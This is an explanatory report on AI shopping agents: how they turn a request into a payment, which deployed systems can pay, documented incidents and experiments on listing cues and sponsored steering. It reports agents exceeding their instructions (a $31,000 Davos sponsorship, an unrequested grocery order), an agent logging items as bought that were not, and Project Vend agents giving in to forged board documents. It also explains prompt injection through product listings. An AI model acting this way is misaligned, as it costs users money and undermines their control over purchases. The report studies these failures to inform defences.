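# How AI shopping agents are manipulated into bad purchases, and what limits the damage

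## How a shopping agent turns a request into a payment

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for, chooses, negotiates or pays for goods on a user's behalf. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* distinguishes agents from chatbots because they carry out tasks with several steps instead of only answering questions. Most shopping agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. Software around the model turns its output into actions. When the model writes a search query, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model receives. The model then writes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the agent has bought something or stopped.

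This design gives sellers a way to manipulate the agent, because the user's instructions and the seller's product page reach the model as text in the same stream. The model has to distinguish instructions from facts and sales talk. The counterparty, meaning the person, business or AI agent on the selling side, writes much of what the agent reads, and its interests differ from the user's. It gains from a higher price, and it can gain from a sale that leaves the user worse off.

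### The stages of a purchase

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular phone, new and unlocked, for no more than $1,200. The purchase has six stages: instruction, search, comparison, negotiation, commitment and payment. A real agent may skip a stage or go back to an earlier one.

At the instruction stage, the agent reads the user's message, any stored preferences, and a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the agent). No seller has written any of this. The agent can ask questions or start work, and some services let the user set rules in advance. On Shopify's Shop platform, a shopper can set a spending limit or ask for fast delivery only, according to UA.News' *Shopify to open over 1 billion product listings to AI agents*. The instruction about the phone gives the agent a $1,200 spending limit but leaves out an important number, how much the phone is worth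 to the user.

Sellers enter the process when the agent searches for products. The agent writes a query and gets back titles, prices and short descriptions, written by sellers and ranked by a search engine or marketplace. Some of this comes from ordinary web pages and some from product feeds, which are files of prices and stock that shops upload for machines to read. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI advises shops to supply such feeds. The agent can open some results and ignore the rest, so a listing can drop out before the agent reads its full page. In a Gartner survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 39% of senior marketing leaders had already tailored product information, pricing or offers for decisions by machines and agents.

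To compare the phones on its shortlist, the agent opens the full listings and reads specifications, delivery terms, ratings and reviews. The seller wrote the description, customers or people posing as customers wrote the reviews, and the shop chose how to display those reviews. The agent can also check prices at other shops. This is its best chance to form a reference price, an estimate of the normal price from sources the seller does not control, but the agent can buy a phone without checking.

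When prices are negotiable, the agent exchanges messages with the seller, who can adjust each offer to what the agent has just disclosed. The agent can ask questions, make or accept an offer, walk away, or reveal the user's budget. The seller may also use software to negotiate. In January 2026 Google introduced Business Agent, which TechRadar's *Google is going all-out on "agentic shopping" with new AI ecommerce tools* describes as a virtual sales assistant that companies can train on their own data and use to promote related products.

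At the commitment stage, the agent reads the merchant's checkout page, which shows the items, total and delivery options, and places the order. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* lists three tools that Shopify provides at this stage for agents running in the buyer's browser: one inspects the checkout, one changes details such as the address, and one submits the order once the buyer has authorised it. A mistake wastes only time until the order is submitted, after which the user needs a cancellation, a return or a refund.

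Many services put a confirmation step here, where the agent must stop and get the user's approval. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, shows the user the merchant, items, total cost and selected card, and asks for a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The article does not list a comparison price among the details shown.

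Payment then runs through the card network. In ChatGPT Wallet, the network issues a token, a limited-use substitute for the card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, the agent passes the delivery address and contact details to the merchant and can then read the merchant's confirmation. The confirmation matters because, as Hindustan Times notes, OpenAI warns that an approved payment does not always mean the order was placed. The token protects the card number from theft, but it does not prevent the agent from paying too much for a phone.

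### What deployed systems can do in late 2026

Many AI shopping tools compare products but leave the purchase to the user. The tool that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2025 suggested a handful of products, let the user rate them, searched further and then linked to the shops (Jones, *OpenAI launches shopping assistant*, 2025). OpenAI had also tried selling inside the chat with Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, and charged merchants a small fee on completed purchases. Instant Checkout struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI moved away from it and released a new version of its product discovery and comparison service in March 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026). An assistant that only recommends products can still mislead its user, but a person has to act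 on the bad advice before any money moves.

By mid-November 2026 several agents could also pay, mostly with the user's approval for each purchase:

- OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) limits the wallet at first to "dots", the company's always-on personal agents, and to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI takes no share of the payments for now, Anews reports.
- Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. It works in the background across a user's connected apps and can buy online with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times.
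- Shopify lets shoppers connect an agent of their own to a Shop account, search more than a billion listings and pay in the conversation. The shopper must approve every purchase, UA.News reports.
- Google opened purchases inside its Gemini app and the AI Mode of its search engine to eligible US shoppers in January, and began extending them to Canada on 4 November. The customer pays with Google Pay and the shop remains the legal seller, according to the Polish outlet MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*.

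Walmart has gone furthest towards purchases that nobody reviews. Its 21 October announcement, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), introduced Agent Profiles, which give each AI assistant a separate profile in the customer's account. The customer approves every purchase by default but can let the agent buy alone up to a spending limit such as $50, $100 or $200. According to MediaNews, Walmart may ask for approval even within that limit. The company promised to launch the profiles within a month. OpenAI plans a similar option, with limits by amount, product category and period, but left it out of the wallet's first release.

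Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside shopping agents, including Meta's Muse, and promotes its own Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, according to The Straits Times. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity for allegedly using the agent in its Comet browser to make covert purchases on Amazon.

People still spend little through shopping agents. Digiday cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete the whole purchase for $1.44 billion of US retail sales in 2026, and The Indian Express reports that Uber and DoorDash have seen relatively few orders from agents. There are therefore few real losses to study, and most of what researchers know about manipulation comes from experiments.

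### When a purchase is unfavourable

Deciding whether an agent has bought badly requires a measure. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, score purchases in a simulated market with a formula for the user's gain:

U = V × F − P

V is how much meeting the need is worth to the user, in dollars. F, for fit, is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. P is the price. Not buying gives a gain of zero. A purchase is unfavourable if it leaves the user worse off than not buying, or clearly worse off than an available alternative would have.

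In the invented phone example, the shop lists the phone at $1,000. The median price at comparable shops is $960, which can serve as the reference price. The phone is worth $1,100 to the user, whose budget is $1,200.

| Outcome | Price (P) | Fit (F) | User's gain (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | none | none | $0 |
| Right phone at the median of comparable shops | $960 | 1 | $140 |
| Right phone at the listed price | $1,000 | 1 | $100 |
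| Right phone after the seller raises the price a little | $1,050 | 1 | $50 |
| Right phone after the seller raises the price further | $1,150 | 1 | −$50 |
| Phone locked to another network, no refund | $960 | 0 | −$960 |

The deal at $1,150 is within the budget, so an agent that checks only the budget will accept it. But the phone is worth only $1,100 to the user, who ends up $50 worse off than with no phone at all and $190 worse off than with the same phone at $960. People often set a budget above what an item is worth to them because they name a round ceiling before they know the going price, or leave room for tax and delivery. An agent that treats the ceiling as a target gives that extra room to the seller as profit.

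At $1,050, the user still gains $50. But the purchase is unfavourable if the phone was on sale elsewhere for $960. It is also an overpayment, which means a payment above the listed retail price. A purchase at the listed price of $1,000 is harder to classify, because the extra $40 over the median might get the user a longer warranty or a more reliable shop, and the word "clearly" in the definition allows for such cases.

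The last row shows how much more a product that doesn't fit the request can cost the user than one that is overpriced. The formula is crude, though, because a phone in the wrong colour is not worthless and a locked phone has some resale value. V also exists only in the user's head, so an agent that has never learned it cannot calculate U. The agent can still compare $1,150 with $960 and recognise the bad deal without knowing V.

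### Four causes of a bad purchase

A shopping agent can make a bad purchase without being manipulated. It may misread a specification, miss a delivery charge or overlook the word "unlocked". Jones reported that, according to OpenAI, its 2025 shopping tool, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, found items meeting every part of a request 64% of the time, compared with 37% for ChatGPT's earlier answers about products. Those are the company's own figures, and newer models have since appeared. Because agents make mistakes on their own, a manipulation experiment needs a control group to show how many purchases would have gone wrong anyway.

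A seller persuades the agent by giving it reasons to buy. A listing might mention an award or thousands of happy customers, or a seller in a chat might insist that stock is running out. These claims may be true, exaggerated or invented. The agent is still trying to meet the user's request, but it gives the seller's claims too much weight.

Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. A line hidden in the phone's listing might be written to look like a message from the user or the agent's operator, telling the agent to buy from that shop. The line doesn't need to include reasons to buy the phone, because it replaces the user's goal rather than influencing how the agent pursues it. In practice, prompt injection and persuasion can overlap, since a fake system notice can contain both false claims about rival shops and an order to avoid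 them.

An agent can also favour certain products because its provider earns money from them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. A system prompt encouraged each model, without strictly ordering it, to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time; the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that such steering affects what people choose. In its experiments, with 2,012 participants in total, 61.2% of those who chose an e-book with an assistant instructed to push sponsored titles picked one,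 compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked such titles near the top. Each assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b. Users may have a partial defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiments on twelve models, including GPT-3.5, and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the effect in all of them, though not where the sponsored product was harmful. In all these tests the pressure came from the agent's own side, whereas this report covers manipulation by an outside counterparty who can influence the agent only through what it reads.

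## Cases in which agents made bad deals with real money

Few public accounts describe an agent losing real money. One of the most detailed comes from a small shop that an AI agent ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent bought stock with the business's money and resold it, and its customers pressed it for bad deals. The shop is an imperfect comparison because a shopping agent faces pressure from sellers instead, but both kinds of agent settle prices in conversation with people who can gain at the owner's expense.

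### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. In the first phase, during the first half of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad checkout. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge, and took requests from Anthropic employees over Slack. It could search the web for products and email wholesalers. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to the agent.

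The agent gave numerous discount codes to employees who asked for them, let other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but was offering them again within days.

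An employee light-heartedly asked the agent for a metal cube, and others wanted them too, so the agent bought a lot of them. It quoted prices without doing any research and offered the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a supplier tricked the agent into buying them.

Anthropic reports that the shop did not make money, and charts its net value without stating a total. A later chart of weekly results shows the heaviest losses in April and May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Some of the poor results came from the agent's own mistakes rather than manipulation. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic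 had no second shop with ordinary customers for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from persuasion and how much from mistakes.

### Project Vend, phase two

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The business gained a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists the new tools: customer records, a web browser for checking prices, payment links for collecting money before ordering, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic still gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would check every purchase.

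The agent also got an AI supervisor called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and claimed the final say on all financial decisions. In one message it counted $2,649.20 of revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000, miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64, and ruled out any margin below 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80% once the supervisor was in place, and the number of giveaways halved. Its other decisions undid much of that. It refused more than a hundred requests from the shop agent for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and the shop gave up the entire revenue each time. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite the supervisor. Both agents ran on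 the same underlying model, so the supervisor had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

Staff meanwhile tried new tricks. A product engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. The supervisor drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, and both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. The agent then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. Anthropic reports no financial loss from these episodes.

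The accounts improved a great deal. Anthropic says weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and The Decoder describes a chart with steady weekly profits from October 2025. But branded hats sold at a 50% loss, while stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%. As in the first phase, Anthropic published charts but no overall profit figure.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months. Anthropic also notes that its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have improved the shop's finances whichever model ran it. The company suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the remaining problems.

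### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic then looked for testers who were still interested and lent a vending machine to The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, ran the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). The newsroom tested the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend. In Anthropic's own offices, the first phase had run on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second on Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5.

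Wilkins recounts in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the agent began with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit from popular products. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 on an order without approval. It initially refused outlandish requests, and told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

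After the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists, the investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded the agent, over 140 prompts, to give everything away for two hours as an economic experiment. Another employee then convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke company policy, and prices dropped to zero. The agent also ordered bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5 it had earlier refused to buy.

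Seymour Cash, which also supervised this shop, stopped the free promotion. Long then presented forged documents in which "the board" suspended the supervisor's powers and halted all profit-making sales. The supervisor resisted at first, then gave in, and everything became free again. The Journal shut the experiment down after three weeks.

Wilkins reports that the agent ended about $1,000 in debt. If he means $1,000 below zero, the newsroom shop lost closer to $2,000, counting its starting balance. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports combined losses of over $1,000 for the office and newsroom trials. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved that order or the limit failed, but Wilkins's account does not make clear which.

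### A follow-up at Fortune

A newsroom test in 2026 ended better. Before a conference in June, Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune editors and reporters use an agent called Vendo, whose job was to get items for attendees. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the staff immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. One editor used Claude to fake a letter on hotel letterhead, with the names of senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected that request too.

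Vendo had more trouble with an ordinary workload than with the forgery. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

Lichtenberg does not name the model, so it is unclear from the test whether a newer model made the difference. The two forgeries also had different purposes. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson took the refusal as a sign that people cannot easily get illegal goods from AI systems, and a model may have firm reasons to refuse such requests no matter what a letter says. Long's forged documents concerned free snacks, and she had already used 140 prompts to wear the agent down.

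### The Davos speaking slot

Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, used an agent that worked only for him and dealt with a counterparty who had not agreed to take part in any test. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation service from the start-up Shortwave. One evening in January 2026, Heyneman asked it to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed.

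While Heyneman slept, his AI agent searched for people connected with the event, texted them and talked at length with a businessman in Switzerland. It got the speaking slot by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000, which was against Heyneman's original instructions and more than he could pay. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report on the case, adds that the organisers threatened to bar him from the event and that he eventually paid nearly €4,000, about $4,600, just to attend.

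His loss was therefore far smaller than the $31,000 in the headlines, and smaller still if he would have paid to go anyway. The agent agreed to the price in a conversation, without using a payment card, so a card's spending limit could not have stopped it.

The published facts do not show whether the businessman manipulated the agent. He was on the selling side, and the agent accepted a very high price after a long exchange with him, which is consistent with successful persuasion. But the report mentions no false claim, false deadline or planted instruction, and a person can offer a sponsorship package honestly. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, gave another possible explanation, which is that such problems can arise when the user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Heyneman's agent may have had one instruction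 to get him on stage and another about what it could agree to, and may have followed the first at the expense of the second.

Lee benefits from that explanation because it shifts part of the blame from his product to the customer. But he also told CBS News that his company does not yet recommend such agents for shopping. Only the original request and the messages with the businessman could settle the matter. Until someone publishes them, agent error is the safer label because it requires no assumption about what the businessman wrote. Neither news report names the model behind the agent.

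### An unrequested grocery order

Another agent spent money without any pressure from a seller. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, to compare grocery prices. It ordered eggs for delivery instead, at a cost of $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which lists GPT-4 among the systems involved. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was still investigating why Operator occasionally failed to ask. The purchase shows that an agent can skip a confirmation step even when no one is trying to make it do so.

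### Fake shops in AI recommendations

Some criminals copy a real shop's website and wait for an AI system to recommend the copy, which is easier than arguing with a shopping agent. The shopper then pays for goods that never arrive. In 2026 National Trading Standards, which enforces consumer protection law in England and Wales, issued a warning about this with Ask Silver, a free scam-checking service. Ask Silver had found that AI search results were recommending cloned shops, some of which drew hundreds of visitors a day that way.

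National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* lists five fake web addresses. Four imitate the name of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley, and the fifth looks like a misspelling of Dunelm, a homeware chain. The agency does not say how many victims there were or how much they lost.

The agency's explanation for the recommendations is also weaker than the headline suggests. It writes that criminals are "poisoning" models, meaning that they plant malicious documents in the data from which a model learns. It cites a 2025 research paper to show that such an attack is feasible, but offers no evidence that the people behind these five sites carried one out. Chatbots with web search could pick up a fake shop more simply, by reading current pages as a search engine does. The distinction affects the remedy, because a provider can remove a fake site from its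 search results much more easily than it can retrain a model.

In *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, describes losing the money on a swimsuit and a pair of shorts. She ordered them from a website that ChatGPT had recommended and that she thought was a popular brand's official site. The 50% discount seemed good but not suspicious. Nothing arrived, and the real company told her that it had never received an order. One later passage calls the store legitimate, but the rest of the article describes a copy. OpenAI responded that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results and had acted on those it had identified. Caswell does not say which version of ChatGPT she used.

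AI tools other than ChatGPT also send shoppers to fake shops. Podqi, a firm that monitors the web for intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. Perplexity described a fake shop for the clothing brand Stussy as the official site and a good place to find "guaranteed authentic items". The 18% figure probably overstates the danger to a shopper's money, since an invalid link may lead nowhere and a seller of counterfeits may at least send something. Podqi also sells brand protection, so it may have an interest in making the problem look serious. Even so, a mistake like the Stussy answer would lose the shopper money if the same system could also make the purchase.

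### Stress tests, errors and frauds

Project Deal, another experiment with real goods, put AI agents on both sides of the deal. Claude agents traded belongings for Anthropic's employees and could complete deals without asking them. Anthropic ran the market four times, but goods changed hands after only one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In two of the other runs, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented some participants. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. That gap would matter in a real market, but nobody handed over a bike at those prices, so the table leaves Project Deal out.

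| Type | Case | What went wrong | Known cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited stress test | Project Vend, phase one (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Customers obtained discounts and free items; the agent priced metal cubes below cost | A net loss, with no total stated | Anthropic |
| Invited stress test | Project Vend, phase two (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5) | The agents nearly signed an illegal onion contract and accepted a false election result | Weekly profits from October 2025 | Anthropic; The Decoder |
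| Invited stress test | Wall Street Journal newsroom (set-ups from both phases) | Reporters obtained free stock, a PlayStation 5 and a fish, and used forged board documents | About $1,000, possibly more | Wilkins |
| Invited stress test | Fortune newsroom (model not named) | The agent rejected a forged letter but lost track of orders | None reported | Lichtenberg |
| Agent error, cause disputed | Heyneman's Davos slot (model not named) | The agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship against instructions | About $4,600 to attend; sponsorship unpaid | The Star |
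| Agent error | Fowler's groceries (OpenAI's Operator) | The agent bought groceries when asked to compare prices | $31.43 | AI Incident Database |
| Fraud by outsiders | Cloned British shops (AI search tools) | AI systems recommended shops that take payment and send nothing | No total published | National Trading Standards |
| Fraud by outsiders | Caswell's swimsuit (ChatGPT) | ChatGPT recommended a copy of a brand's shop | $150 | Tom's Guide |

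None of the eight is a confirmed case of a seller persuading an ordinary consumer's agent to make a bad purchase. Heyneman's comes closest, but he was a start-up founder looking for a stage, and nobody has shown that the seller misled his agent. In the fake-shop cases, the shoppers placed the orders themselves. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety because so few people let agents pay. Overpayment is also harder to notice than fraud, which fake-shop customers discover when the parcel never comes. Someone whose agent paid $1,050 for a phone available elsewhere for $960 still receives the phone and may never look up the other price.

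## How product listings steer an agent's choice

Few users will check the prices of products the agent didn't buy, so researchers have built test shops where they know every price in advance. They randomly change details of a listing and record whether the agent buys a different product.

Much of this work concerns cues, which are pieces of seller-written content, such as popularity claims, that can shift the agent's choice without changing the price. The marketplace also influences the choice by deciding where a product appears on the page and which products get a badge such as "Overall Pick", and customers influence it through their ratings. Sellers can write cues for free but may have to pay for a better position.

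### A randomised mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES. It stocked eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight Amazon listings for each. The agent received a screenshot of the eight listings in two rows of four and was told to pick a good product for a typical person. The shop had no separate product pages, so the agent had to choose from the results page alone.

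Some of the tests had only one right answer. When the instruction set a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) almost always chose correctly. Agents did worse when they had to notice a bargain themselves. When one listing was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones and the agent had not been told to look for the lowest price, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. These mistakes cost little (a dollar on a $100 product), and they were much rarer when the discount was 10%.

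For the main experiment, the team generated 500 random versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags at random. Random assignment makes it easier to tell what caused a sale, which is hard in a real shop because good products tend to collect both badges and prominent positions.

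The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model to the choices. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

The table shows how three changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

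| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

In the flight-booking tests described earlier, models often recommended sponsored flights because their operator encouraged it. Here, without such encouragement, the "Sponsored" tag made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. Advertising may still pay, because it usually buys a better position, and position had a much larger effect than the tag.

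All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product only 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving the product to the top left corner produced only half that increase. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth, so a marketplace has no single position to sell that is best for all three models.

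When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot of the page with a plain ranked list of product data, the order still affected the agents' choices, so the page layout does not fully explain these preferences. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some of the position effect remained.

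The team also tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a description. They recorded each product's share of purchases over 200 trials and picked one product at random. They gave a second AI model the page, the product's features and every competitor's share, and told it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffled positions. The rewritten product's share rose on average by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

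Despite those averages, the new description made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model. In the rest, the gains were sometimes large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller rewrote a description in each test, and the gains might shrink if competitors did the same.

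Newer models appear to behave similarly. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports that position effects differ between models, that the models choose sponsored products less often and platform-endorsed products much more often, and that rewriting a product's description can make them more likely to choose it.

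### Agents compared with people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) included human shoppers for comparison, which the mock-shop study lacked. The team, based mainly at MIT, built ABxLab, software that sits between a website and an agent and alters the pages before the agent reads them. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

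In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers either left both pages unchanged or added one of ten sentences below one product's title. These included a best-seller claim, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter and a warning that the offer would end within the hour. In the first of three versions of the experiment, the products differed moderately in price and rating. In the second they had equal ratings, and in the third they had equal ratings and prices.

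The added sentences affected the agent's choice most when little else distinguished the products. They shifted GPT-5's probability of choosing a product by 13.4 percentage points when prices and ratings differed, and by 53.3 points when both were equal. For Claude Sonnet 4 the shift grew from 37.2 to 55.9 points, and for o3 from 7.7 to 48.4. The Wirecutter recommendation had the largest effect on average. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, but a free product is a real saving, so an agent is right to respond to it.

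The smallest models' choices sometimes didn't depend on the content. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, and the added sentences had almost no effect on its choices.

To compare agents with people, the researchers had 30 participants each make 50 choices between the same products. The added sentences shifted their choices by 9.9 points. A higher rating shifted them by 5 points and a lower price by 9.4, but neither effect was statistically significant in so small a group. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured.

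Their figures do not fully support that conclusion. The human participants saw only the version in which prices and ratings differed. In that version, the added sentences shifted the choices of nine of the 17 models less than they shifted people's choices. Those nine include o3, o4 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and both Gemini models were at least about three times as responsive as people. Much of the overall gap between agents and people comes from ratings and prices, and most users would want an agent to notice a lower price.

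Stated user preferences could weaken or strengthen a cue's effect. When the instructions to six of the models said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When the instructions said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them almost every time and largely disregarded price and ratings.

### Putting a price on a cue

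A shift in an agent's choices does not show how much money a user could lose. If two products are identical and cost the same, an agent that always picks the one with a popularity claim does its user no harm. The user loses money when the seller raises that product's price and the agent still picks it.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how far the price can rise. They define a cue's price-equivalent as the extra price at which an agent chooses the product carrying the cue only half the time over a matched product without it. Their audit works as follows:

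1. The researchers create two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and with neutral descriptions of similar length.
2. They add one sentence, the cue, to one of the descriptions.
3. They show the model both products and ask which it would recommend to a customer. It may answer only "Left" or "Right".
4. They counterbalance the trials. Each product carries the cue in half of them, and the product with the cue appears first in half of them, so a preference for one product or position cannot pass for an effect of the cue.
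5. They raise the price of the product with the cue by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and finally 26%, while the other price stays the same.
6. They find the point at which the model's choices of the cued product fall to 50%, drawing a straight line between the two nearest price steps.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model picks the cued product 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 30% of the time at an 18% premium. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at a 14% premium, so the cue's price-equivalent is 14%.

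The formal definition is

PE_Q(c₁ : c₀ | M, π) = inf { g : S_Q(g | c₁ : c₀, M, π) ≤ ½ }

Here c₁ is the cue and c₀ is what the other product has instead, usually nothing. M is the model and its prompt, Q is the set of product pairs, and π gives equal weight to the four arrangements of cue and position. S_Q is the probability that the model picks the cued product when it costs a proportion g more than the other, averaged over the pairs and arrangements. The infimum, written "inf", is the smallest premium g at which that probability is one half or less.

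Each cue normally required 1,152 trials, from six product pairs, eight price levels and 24 repetitions. The main audit came to 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took the full set of tests. Six of its cue conditions for headphones won at least 95% of choices at equal price:

| Sentence added to the headphones | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
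|---|---|---|
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 100% | 19.8% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| The same claim, against a neutral sentence of equal length | at least 95% | 10.6% |
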